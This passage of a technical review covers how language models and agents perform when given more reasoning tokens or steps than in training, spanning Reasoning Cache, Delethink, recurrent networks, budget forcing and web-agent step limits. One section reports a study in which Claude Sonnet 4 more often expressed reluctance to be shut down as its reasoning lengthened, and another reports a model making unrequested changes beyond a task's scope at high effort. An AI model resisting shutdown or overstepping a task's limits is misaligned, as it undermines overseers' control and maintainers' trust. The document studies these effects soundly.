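This test supports the claim that the progress reward beats the alternatives at equal budgets, but it is weak evidence that accuracy keeps rising beyond the training budget. Regret per token averages the shortfall over the whole run, so it can keep falling after accuracy has stopped rising. If a model's accuracy climbs steadily from 0 to 40% over the first 16,000 tokens and then stays there, its average shortfall from perfect accuracy still drops from 80 points at 16,000 tokens to 70 points at 32,000. The published settings for the reinforcement-learning version also list a maximum answer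 length of 24,576 tokens. If that was the actual cap, 32,768 tokens is only a third beyond it.

Another comparison from the same study is consistent with the e3 results. DeepScaleR's developers trained their model first with a budget of 8,000 tokens and then with 16,000. When Qu and colleagues made the earlier version keep reasoning up to 16,000 tokens, its regret was similar to the later version's.

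### Telling the model its budget

Budget-conditioned training gives the model a length to aim for. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck put a target number of tokens in each prompt. They reward correct answers and apply a penalty that grows with the difference between the target and the actual length. Training targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens into the reasoning at intervals to indicate the remaining budget.

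Both methods mainly control the length of a model's reasoning. A model trained on targets of up to 4,000 tokens is still within its trained range when it writes about 3,000 on request. Even if it wrote 16,000 on request, the extra tokens could be padding. To show compute extrapolation, it would have to be more accurate at 16,000 tokens than at 4,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried one stated budget, which did not reduce budget internalization. Training across many targets still might, because the model has no single limit to learn.

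### Reasoning, summarising and starting again

Qu and colleagues trained a different model to alternate between attempting a solution and correcting it. At test time, they kept only the last 2,048 tokens in its context. Because the context didn't keep growing, the model could go through many more rounds of correction and run far beyond its training length.

Wu and colleagues make this kind of restart the basis of Reasoning Cache, which uses the same loop in training and at test time:

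1. The model receives the problem and a summary of the work so far, which is empty at first. It reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. From that reasoning and the old summary, the model writes a new summary of at most 2,048 tokens, usually one or two paragraphs.
3. The harness discards the reasoning and starts the next turn with only the problem and the new summary.
4. After a set number of turns, the answer from the last stretch of reasoning counts.

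One example problem asks for distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. In the first stretch of reasoning, the model tries many combinations. The summary records the best one it found, 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, and the model begins the next stretch by checking it. Context compaction in agents works similarly.

The loop avoids both problems of long answers, because no stretch of reasoning is longer than those the model was trained on, and the model can't end the run early when the harness sets the number of turns. It relies on the model being better at continuing from a summary than at solving the problem from scratch. Using the full previous reasoning instead of a summary worked less well, as did using summaries much shorter than a paragraph.

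In training, the model goes through three turns per problem. The algorithm picks two of the resulting summaries, has the model generate eight continuations from each, and rewards the continuations that reach the right answer. A later training stage starts from stored summaries, so the model can practise continuing from late in a run without regenerating the whole run.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the November 2025 edition of HMMT, which took place after the model's release:

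| Training | How the model ran | Test budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | One answer | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| None beyond the released model | Loop | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| Standard GRPO at 32,000 tokens | One answer | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| Standard GRPO at 32,000 tokens | Loop | 192,000 | 60.2% |
| Reasoning Cache | Loop | 192,000 | 66.3% |

Wu and colleagues report that their trained model's score rises from 40% to nearly 70% at 512,000 tokens. The starting score is almost exactly what the untrained model scores at 16,000 tokens, so the 30-point gain may include the effect of the training as well as that of the larger budget. The two effects can be separated at 192,000 tokens, where the loop alone adds 17 points and the training adds about 10 more.

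The size of the training budget is also debatable. The factor of 32 is relative to a single turn of 16,000 tokens. A training run contained three turns, or up to 48,000 tokens of reasoning, which would make the factor about 11. The stored summaries also exposed the model to still later points in a run. For the untrained model, even the 16,000 figure is an estimate, based on 99% of its answers ending within that length.

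Some of the improvement appears to come from solving problems that were previously beyond the model's ability. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 separate attempts. With the loop and 256,000 tokens per run, the original model solved 20% of them in at least one of 16 runs, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

Ordinary training with a larger budget is still competitive. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a version of the same model that its developers trained for long reasoning. On HMMT, it scored 62.5% in a single answer of up to 81,000 tokens, about 4 points below the Reasoning Cache model at 192,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, it scored 81.3%, compared with 74.9% for the Reasoning Cache model.

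The training also doesn't reward the model for using a turn to gather information that would only help later, because it scores each continuation on its own answer. Wu and colleagues tried rewarding summaries that led to correct continuations, but this made the results worse. A good summary of a hard problem often received no reward because the problem was too hard to solve in the next turn.

### Carrying over the last few thousand tokens

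*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) also keeps each stretch of reasoning short, but without a summary. Its method, Delethink, lets the model reason for 8,000 tokens, then deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model continues for another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. A process is "Markovian" if its next step depends only on its present state. Because the reward depends on the final answer, training encourages the model to write down what it will need before the older text is deleted.

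The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with up to five chunks per rollout, or a total of 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens. For comparison, they trained the same model with standard reinforcement learning and a single 24,000-token context. The Delethink model matched or slightly beat the standard model within that budget. Beyond it, the standard model levelled off, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, more than five times its training budget. The Delethink model needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some AIME 2025 problems.

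Part of this improvement comes from working in chunks rather than from the training. On AIME problems, the original model also kept improving past 32,000 tokens when it ran in chunks, while its ordinary answers had stopped improving by then. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that a model is less inclined to end its answer when it never sees a long history. If so, the method works partly by hiding the cue that the budget is running out.

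Short chunks also reduce the compute needed for long training, because with chunks of a fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning rather than to its square. The researchers estimate that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens per answer would take 27 months on a single Nvidia H100 chip with ordinary reasoning and 7 months with Delethink. They used Delethink to train the model for 150 more steps on harder problems, with a budget of 96,000 tokens. The model then matched or beat the earlier version running with a budget of 128,000 tokens, while its answers averaged about 40,000.

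Wu and colleagues compared the two loops on the same 4-billion-parameter model, without training it for either one. Reasoning Cache scored higher at every budget, while Delethink levelled off near the model's ordinary score. A Delethink run ends when the model gives a final answer, whereas Reasoning Cache starts another turn in which the model can check the answer or try a different approach. The comparison does not show which method is better after training.

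### How far the evidence reaches

| Method | Model trained | Training budget (tokens) | Largest test budget | Tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3 | 1.7 billion parameters | 8,000, then 16,000 | 32,000 | None |
| Progress reward | 1.5 and 7 billion | 16,000, or possibly 24,576 | 32,768 | None |
| Reasoning Cache | 4 billion | 16,000 per stretch, three stretches | 512,000 | Science |
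| Delethink | 1.5 billion | 24,000 in chunks | 128,000 | Science and coding |

Methods that restart from a short context have reached much larger multiples of their training budgets than methods that change how the model reasons in a single answer, but the model loses whatever it doesn't carry forward. This matters in crosswords, where the solver has to remember every word already in the grid. When Aghajohari and colleagues ran two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, in chunks without training them to work that way, the models did about as well as usual on 7×7 puzzles but worse on 14×14 ones. Wu and colleagues expect Reasoning Cache to have the same weakness on problems that require remembering a long list of failed options. A model that keeps its whole history in context avoids this problem, provided it can still use a history that long.

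Evidence outside mathematics is limited. Delethink's advantage on science and coding questions was modest. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style science problems, Reasoning Cache raised accuracy from 23.3% for the original model to 34.1%, although all its training problems were mathematical. But a model with standard GRPO training reached 33.5% when it ran in the same loop, so Reasoning Cache's training added only 0.6 percentage points over standard training.

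None of these studies trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and all of them rewarded final answers that a program could check. For an operator who can't retrain a model, the most useful result may be that the Reasoning Cache loop works without any training. Going from 16,000 to 192,000 tokens with the loop raised HMMT scores by 17 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models were good at following instructions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained less because it sometimes ignored the summary or left important details out of it.

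## When extra computation makes answers worse

Extra computation can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. This is easiest to study in small recurrent networks, because researchers know exactly how many steps these networks took in training and can add further steps one at a time.

### Networks that repeat one block

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, so it spends the same computation on every problem. A recurrent network reuses one small block of layers. It turns a problem x into an internal state φ₀, and each iteration applies the block r to the latest state:

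φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁)

A few final layers convert the last state into an answer. Every iteration uses the same weights, so the network can run for more iterations after training than during training.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks with 20 iterations on 9×9 mazes, then tested them on 13×13 mazes. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 iterations and more than 70% with 25. Other networks, trained on 32-bit strings, learned to tell whether the number of 1s up to each position was odd or even. With extra iterations, they solved more than 90% of a set of longer strings.

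These gains appeared when the network ran beyond its known training budget. But the researchers took each answer from the iteration where the network was most confident, so a network that found the path at iteration 22 and lost it by iteration 40 could still count as successful.

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues ran similar networks for much longer and found that some lost their answers entirely, a failure they call overthinking. On chess puzzles, networks trained with at most 30 iterations got much worse after about 70.

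They combined two remedies. One, which they call recall, feeds the original problem back in at every iteration:

φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁, x)

Small errors in the state build up over hundreds of iterations, and without recall the network has no other record of the problem. The other remedy changes the training. The network first runs for a random number of iterations without updating its weights. It then starts afresh from the resulting state and runs for another random number, up to a total of 30, and training adjusts the weights to make the resulting answer correct. This teaches the network to improve a half-finished or damaged solution, and discourages behavior tied to a particular iteration, such as doing something only on the fifth.

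Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved none of the 512-bit ones without either remedy, but 97% with both, after about 200 iterations, nearly seven times the training maximum. Recall alone reached the same accuracy but needed about twice as many iterations. The training change mattered more on mazes. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 83% of 59×59 mazes with recall alone and 97% with both remedies. They also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and most of the failures had a single wrong pixel.

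Bansal and colleagues also briefly tried a training objective that penalised long run times. Networks trained this way solved 94% of the 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes, and only 72% of the 512-bit strings. The pressure to finish early resembles the effect of a length cap on a language model, but the two systems are too different for this to be more than an analogy.

### Why some networks can safely run longer

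In one test, Bansal and colleagues let a network work on a maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its state with the state from a different maze. A network with recall went back to solving the maze in its input, but a network without recall solved the other maze.

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call this property path independence, meaning that the network ends up with the same behaviour wherever it starts, given enough iterations. They illustrate it with two rules. Under x → x + 1, the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps, whereas under x → (x + 1)/2 it approaches 1 from any start, so extra steps can only bring it closer.

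One measure of path independence compares two runs of a network on the same problem, one from its usual starting state and one from the final state of a different problem. The score is the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. On 64-bit strings, networks with scores of 0.99 and 0.62 had accuracies of 100% and 67%.

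A correlation like this could have another cause, so Anil and colleagues retrained twelve networks to change their path independence directly. Starting half the training examples from random noise or randomly varying the number of iterations raised both path independence and accuracy. Penalizing path independence lowered both. This is good evidence that path independence helps a network use extra iterations, at least on small algorithmic problems.

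Extra computation can't help with every task. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a computation that must keep advancing shouldn't aim to settle on a fixed state. One example is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change at every tick. Running the simulation for longer gives its state at a later time, not a better estimate of its current state.

Some recent language models also repeat a block of layers before producing each token. *UpLoop* (2026) trained one with three repetitions, and adding a fourth at test time raised its average benchmark score from 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four. *ARLoop* (2026) trained with up to four repetitions and found no further improvement at five to eight, even after fitting new parameters for the extra repetitions. Results can also depend on chance in training. In *Stabilizing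 Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some runs of the same recipe for binary addition worked far beyond the training lengths, while others failed almost as soon as they exceeded those lengths.

### Making a language model continue

A language model that reasons in text always has the question in its context, which is a kind of recall. But its earlier mistakes also stay in the context, and nothing in its design leads it to the same answer from every starting point.

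*s1* (2025) introduced budget forcing, which Zavidnyi and colleagues later used both to lengthen and to shorten reasoning. The software lengthens reasoning by deleting the marker that ends it and appending "Wait", and shortens it by inserting the marker early. Appending "Wait" raised the s1 model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The model improved by reasoning past the point where it would have stopped by itself, but this may still be within the lengths it was trained on.

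*s1* reports that the gains eventually flatten. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that most or all of the rise in accuracy comes from the other half of the method, cutting answers short. This lowers accuracy at small budgets, so accuracy rises as the limit loosens, even if the model never does better than it would have without intervention. Repeated "Waits" gave erratic results, with accuracy rising at the fourth and falling at the fifth.

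Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether a better prompt than "Wait" exists. They froze the weights of three small reasoning models and used GRPO to train one new token that replaces the end marker. Training allowed one forced continuation per problem and testing allowed up to three, but the test limit of 9,216 tokens was only slightly above the training limit for the smallest model and below it for the other two.

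The learned token helped most on easy problems. On a corrected version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% without forcing, 84.9% with "Wait" and 93.8% with the learned token. On AIME 2025, the same model scored 29.3% without forcing and 30.3% with either token. Where "Wait" didn't help, the learned token gave no statistically significant gain.

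Even whether extra computation raises or lowers scores can depend on how answers are graded. The table shows the smallest model's GSM8K scores with up to three forced continuations. Strict grading accepts only answers in the required format. For the last column, a second language model grades the answers that the strict grader could not parse.

| Method | Answers in the required format | Accuracy, strict grading | Accuracy, with second grader |
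|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 83% | 66.0% | 78.1% |
| "Wait" | 77% | 62.9% | 80.1% |
| Learned token | 96% | 80.9% | 83.7% |

Under strict grading, "Wait" lowers the model's score because it makes the formatting worse, even though the answers get slightly better. More than half of the learned token's apparent gain came from formatting, which its training had rewarded. An operator who sees scores fall at a higher budget should check the format of the answers before concluding that the reasoning got worse. Formatting can't explain every disappointing result with "Wait", though. The model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a 4,000-token cap did no better on AIME with it.

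### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled setup, they either put a phrase such as "think harder" and a token budget in the prompt or used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. In the natural setup, they mentioned no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then compared the accuracy of all the shortest answers with that of all the second shortest, and so on.

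The simplest task was counting. A question might say that you have an apple and an orange, include up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of Python code, and ask how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With the probability statements, Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. With the Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. In their written reasoning, the models tried to use every detail in the prompt, considering the simple answer and then returning to the irrelevant material.

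OpenAI's o3 resisted the distractors better. It typically went wrong when the researchers made a trivial question look like a famous puzzle. In one version, they gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started calculating. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

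Another task was to predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study predict the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. The problem largely disappeared when the model was shown 8 or 16 other students along with their grades.

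The last of the main tasks used logic puzzles in which the solver works out who has which property from a list of clues. The largest puzzle takes about 6,400 tokens to solve if every deduction goes well, and the models were allowed 16,000. In the natural setup, Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse in their longer answers. Results were less regular in the controlled setup, where Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its reasoning got longer.

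Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures. On several standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant information in the questions, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. The study therefore shows that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. It also doesn't show what happens beyond a training budget, because the developers' training limits are unknown and reasoning budgets of up to about 16,000 tokens were normal for these models.

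The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about AI safety. One set, Survival Instinct, includes a question about whether the model is okay with its developers' decision to unplug it. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any preference about being turned off, but with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens it often said it was reluctant to stop.

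This result is easy to overstate. The researchers chose Survival Instinct for close analysis because its trends were the clearest, and most of the other question sets showed flat or noisy trends. On the same questions, o3's acceptance rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1's stayed at 71–72%. Sonnet 4's responses often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real or simulated. Above all, the test had Sonnet 4 choose between written answers, which is weak evidence about what an agent would do to avoid a shutdown.

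### Telling the causes apart

Harder questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Length and error will therefore be correlated across a set of questions even if length does no harm, so the raw correlation does not show how a larger budget affects accuracy.

Gema and colleagues' natural setup removes this problem by comparing answers to the same question. It still doesn't show that length causes errors, because an early mistake may lead the model to write a longer answer. The controlled setup is closer to a real experiment because it changes the requested budget. However, the request only loosely determines the actual length, and a phrase like "think harder" may also change the model's approach.

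With five probability distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest when it chose its own length, but the controlled setup showed no such drop. Much of R1's decline may therefore reflect a tendency to write longer answers when confused. Opus 4 declined in both setups, which is better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowered accuracy. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell more steeply when models chose their own length. Gema and colleagues read this as a sign of overthinking, but it would also happen if models wrote longer answers when confused.

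Budget forcing allows a cleaner comparison, because the reasoning is identical up to the moment of intervention. One can record the answer before and after each "Wait" and count the changes in both directions. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions, and another round of reasoning changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability c and a wrong answer to a right one with probability g. Its new accuracy is

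a(1 − c) + (1 − a)g

Suppose each round of revision makes 5% of correct answers wrong (c) and corrects 10% of wrong ones (g). After one round, a model that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 78%, while one that starts at 40% rises to 44%. If the two rates never changed, repeated rounds would bring both models to g/(g + c), or about 67%. Real rates vary between questions and rounds, but the calculation shows how the same intervention can help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. Opus 4 started the counting task near 100%, so revision could add almost nothing to its accuracy. An agent that is allowed to revise submitted work can likewise replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

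An average score also doesn't show whether a model has become more erratic or has shifted toward a particular wrong answer. On the grades task, longer reasoning did more than add noise to Opus 4's predictions. Noise alone would have made them follow every feature less closely, but they followed sleep and stress more closely. The logic puzzles show signs of growing variability. In the shortest answers, models worked through the clues methodically, while in the longest they often tried every arrangement and doubted sound deductions. A direct test would be to sample many answers at each budget and take the most common one. If the problem is erratic reasoning, this should recover most of the lost accuracy. If distractors have consistently misled the model, the most common answer will still be wrong.

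### Higher effort settings on current models

Evidence from 2026 suggests that extra computation can also make answers worse by leading a model to do more than the task calls for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes an effort setting that lets customers trade cost against performance. The model's score drops at the maximum setting on two coding benchmarks, FrontierCode and Frontier-Bench, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

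*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change, not just whether the code works. Its 150 tasks can include limits on which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. If the maintainers consider a limit essential, an agent that breaks it scores zero on that task, even if its code is correct.

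One of the benchmark's developers told The Decoder that unrequested changes explain the drop. In his example, Opus 5 at low effort fixed a problem by changing one character, while at the second-highest setting it rewrote the surrounding code. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic also lists over-engineering and unproductive self-checking among the model's weaknesses. However, Cognition's *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) says that the model tends to make targeted fixes rather than large rewrites when it repairs bugs. A single example can't show how much of the drop comes from unrequested changes, but rescoring the same solutions without the limits on scope would.

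The explanation also covers only FrontierCode, not the drop on Frontier-Bench. Maximum effort doesn't always lower scores. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the same model scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 97.5% at both levels on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

Leaderboards can hide these declines. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting and publishes the score from the best setting. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists a score of 54.6 on the 100 hardest tasks for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, at medium effort. An operator who assumed that this score came from the highest setting, and chose that setting, would pay more for worse results. Anthropic offers these settings in its product and presumably trained its models to use them, so the declines probably occur at levels of computation the models were trained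 with.

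## Allowing more steps than the agent was trained on

In an agent's loop, the result of each action becomes the next observation. Reasoning for longer before an action only reworks information the agent already has, while another action can bring in new information, such as an error message or a page of hotel reviews. Another action can also change the environment permanently, for example by deleting the wrong file.

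An operator may raise a step limit because the task has become longer, or to allow the agent more steps on the same task. A task that needs 200 actions gives the agent more chances to fail than one that needs 50, but raising the limit to 200 on a 50-action task doesn't add chances to fail if the agent stops when the work is done.

### The constant-error model

Suppose a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and no mistake can be repaired. The whole task then succeeds with probability

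p^n

At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time and a 200-step task 13%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to give the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has even odds of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has even odds of finishing one of 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step lets it finish tasks ten times as long with the same odds.

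In this formula, n is the number of steps the task needs, not the number the operator allows. If the task needs 20 steps, the predicted success rate is 82% whether the limit is 50 or 200. A higher limit makes no difference here because the formula leaves out recovery. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, the share of steps that do lasting harm falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the success rate on a task that needs 200 steps rises from 13% to 67%. Repairs take extra steps, so a generous limit helps most when the agent is good at recovering.

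The model also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the language model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the language models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

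To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the context barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, even these models became less accurate at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier mistakes.

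Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most current agents reason before acting, so self-conditioning may matter less for them. But an agent that has already edited a dozen files can't disregard its earlier work so easily. The study also doesn't establish how many turns the models were trained on, so these failures may have occurred within that number.

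Some skills matter only when steps depend on one another. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained grade-school math problems so that each answer became an input to the next. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If it had solved each problem in a chain at the same rate, independently of the others, it would have solved 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three, but it solved 35% and 20%. The model worked through each chain in a single answer, without an environment, but agents also have to keep track of intermediate results.

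### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

Training an agent on long tasks can fail to prepare it for them. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that had the same decision rules and differed only in how many actions they needed. In Sudoku, for example, more empty cells mean more actions, but the rules for filling a cell stay the same. They also used web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. Longer tasks alone were enough to make reinforcement learning severely unstable. *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the study, describes performance collapsing during training on the longer puzzles but not on the shorter ones.

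Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to exploration and credit assignment. An agent that fills each cell correctly 80% of the time gets 5 cells in a row right in about a third of its attempts, but 30 in a row in only about one in 800. If the only reward comes from finishing the puzzle, the algorithm has almost no successes to learn from. Credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the result, also gets harder, because one late mistake counts against every correct action before it.

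Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agentic ESOpt* that the variance of such updates grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions if the result depends only weakly on each one. They tested evolution strategies as an alternative. This method makes random changes to the whole model, runs the altered copies on complete tasks and shifts the model toward the changes that scored well. It was competitive with reinforcement learning on Sudoku puzzles with 5 or 10 empty cells, and 12.5 percentage points ahead on puzzles with 15. That fits the credit-assignment explanation, but the lead amounts to only four puzzles in a test set of 32.

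Kim and colleagues found two remedies that reduce the number of decisions between rewards:

- **Macro actions** bundle several actions into one turn. If the agent fills three cells at a time, 30 cells take 10 decisions. According to WisPaper, letting the agent choose how many actions to bundle worked better than fixing the number.
- **Subgoals** divide the task into parts that a program can check, such as one 3×3 block of the Sudoku grid. The agent earns a reward for each part, so a late mistake doesn't cancel the credit for earlier work.

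Both made training more stable and improved performance. Models trained with fewer decisions per task also did better on tasks longer than those in training, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45, which is 1.5 times the training maximum. This is probably because stable training makes each step more reliable, and in the constant-error model a small gain in reliability greatly increases the length of task an agent can manage.

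The gains have limits. labindex's *horizon length*, another summary, reports that the main model was the very small Qwen3-1.7B and that training eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the horizon again. The agents also struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique absent from training. Real tasks that take twice as long often require something new as well as more steps.

Transfer to longer tasks was much weaker in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026). The same small model learned 4-step workflows perfectly by imitating examples, but it completed only 25% of 8-step workflows and no 16-step ones. Even when given the correct earlier steps, the model chose the right action on steps after the fourth only 68.8% of the time in 8-step workflows and 50.4% in 16-step ones. Its own earlier mistakes therefore can't explain the drop in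 accuracy beyond the training length. If the first four steps always succeed and the other four each succeed 68.8% of the time, the constant-error model predicts 22% success on 8-step workflows, close to the actual 25%. However, longer workflows also contained more accumulated material, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that material from that of the number of steps.

The results in *h1* fall between these two. Motwani and colleagues trained their model on gradually longer chains of problems. Accuracy more than doubled on chains one problem longer than any in training, but remained low. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, and training on up to four raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%. Training only on single problems brought no such improvement on long chains.

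### Giving web agents more room on the same task

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied the other case, where the task stays the same but the agent may take more steps. The agent, built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, was tested on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of shopping, forum and other websites. Most tasks need about 6 steps, and the agent could take up to 30.

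The researchers first tried a method that needs no training. Whenever the agent declared the task complete, they prompted it to check again, and it could then continue acting. This raised the success rate from about 24% to 28%. Spending a similar number of tokens on longer reasoning before each action, or on sampling several candidate actions and taking a vote, gained less than 3 points. Repeated checks eventually led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones. With 62 test tasks, the gain of about 4 points is two or three tasks. Nobody outside Google knows how many steps Gemma's training allowed, so the result shows only that acting past the agent's usual stopping point can help.

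Shen and colleagues limited agents to 5, 10 or 20 steps per task during training and taught them to imitate only the successful runs. The agent trained with 5 steps often stopped too early in tests that allowed many more. This is budget internalization in steps instead of tokens. The method never penalises runs that hit the limit, so the most likely cause is that every success the agent learned from was short. This agrees with Zavidnyi and colleagues, who found that removing the penalty for truncated answers left most of the damage in place.

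Training with a high limit of 20 steps from the start caused different problems. The agent learned slowly, and at first it treated going back or clicking random links as valuable in itself, because some successful runs happened to include those actions.

Shen and colleagues therefore raised the limit during training. They compared two schedules that started at 10 steps and were capped at 30. One added a step per training round, and the other used multiples of 10, so it reached 30 by the third round. After ten rounds, the success rate was 29.5% with the slower schedule and 32.3% with the faster one. This comparison is weak evidence about which schedule is better in the long run, because the difference is less than two tasks out of 62 and the slower schedule had only reached about 20 steps by then. *KLong* (2026) applies the same idea to time limits, extending them in stages for tasks that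 take longer than the usual limit.

Shen and colleagues then trained agents with the faster schedule on much larger sets of synthetic tasks, and tested them on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses live websites:

| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
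| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit throughout left the agent worse than no training, apparently because it learned to wander. When the limit rose during training, the agent first learned to finish in fewer steps, then began to use more once the limit reached 30. For example, when one recipe page lacked a baking temperature, it went back to the list and tried another recipe. It also wrote less reasoning per step.

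The extra exploration didn't help everywhere. On GitHub tasks, the agent trained with a rising step limit scored 45.2%, compared with 70.9% for the one limited to 10 steps, partly because it ran web searches instead of using the site's own filters. In one run, the task required a project from 2022, but the agent submitted one it had noted was from 2021, a mistake that more steps would not have fixed.

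The curriculum can teach an agent to use a higher limit. It isn't evidence that an agent will use steps beyond its highest training limit, because this agent had already trained with a limit of 30 steps.

### Finding where extra steps stop helping

In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which raising the step limit stops improving performance. They trained separate 7-billion-parameter agents, each with a fixed limit between 10 and 80 steps. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and payments, the score rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30, then stayed roughly the same for limits up to 60. On BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions, the score was roughly flat for limits between 20 and 50. Raising the limit above these ranges made training more expensive without consistently improving the score.

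Their controller adjusts the limit K during training, based on the lengths of recent successful runs:

new K = 0.9 × old K + 0.1 × (P90 + 10)

P90 is the length within which 90% of the successful runs finished. Suppose the limit is 50 steps and P90 is 22. The target is P90 plus 10 steps, or 32, and the limit moves a tenth of the way there, to 48.2. If P90 stays at 22, the limit keeps falling toward 32. Without the 10 extra steps, the limit could never grow, because no successful run can be longer than the current limit. If the limit starts so low that almost no runs succeed, the controller has too little data and leaves the limit unchanged.

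These are the average success rates for the larger, 14-billion-parameter agents:

| Step limit during training | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| 15 throughout | 56.6% | 68.8% |
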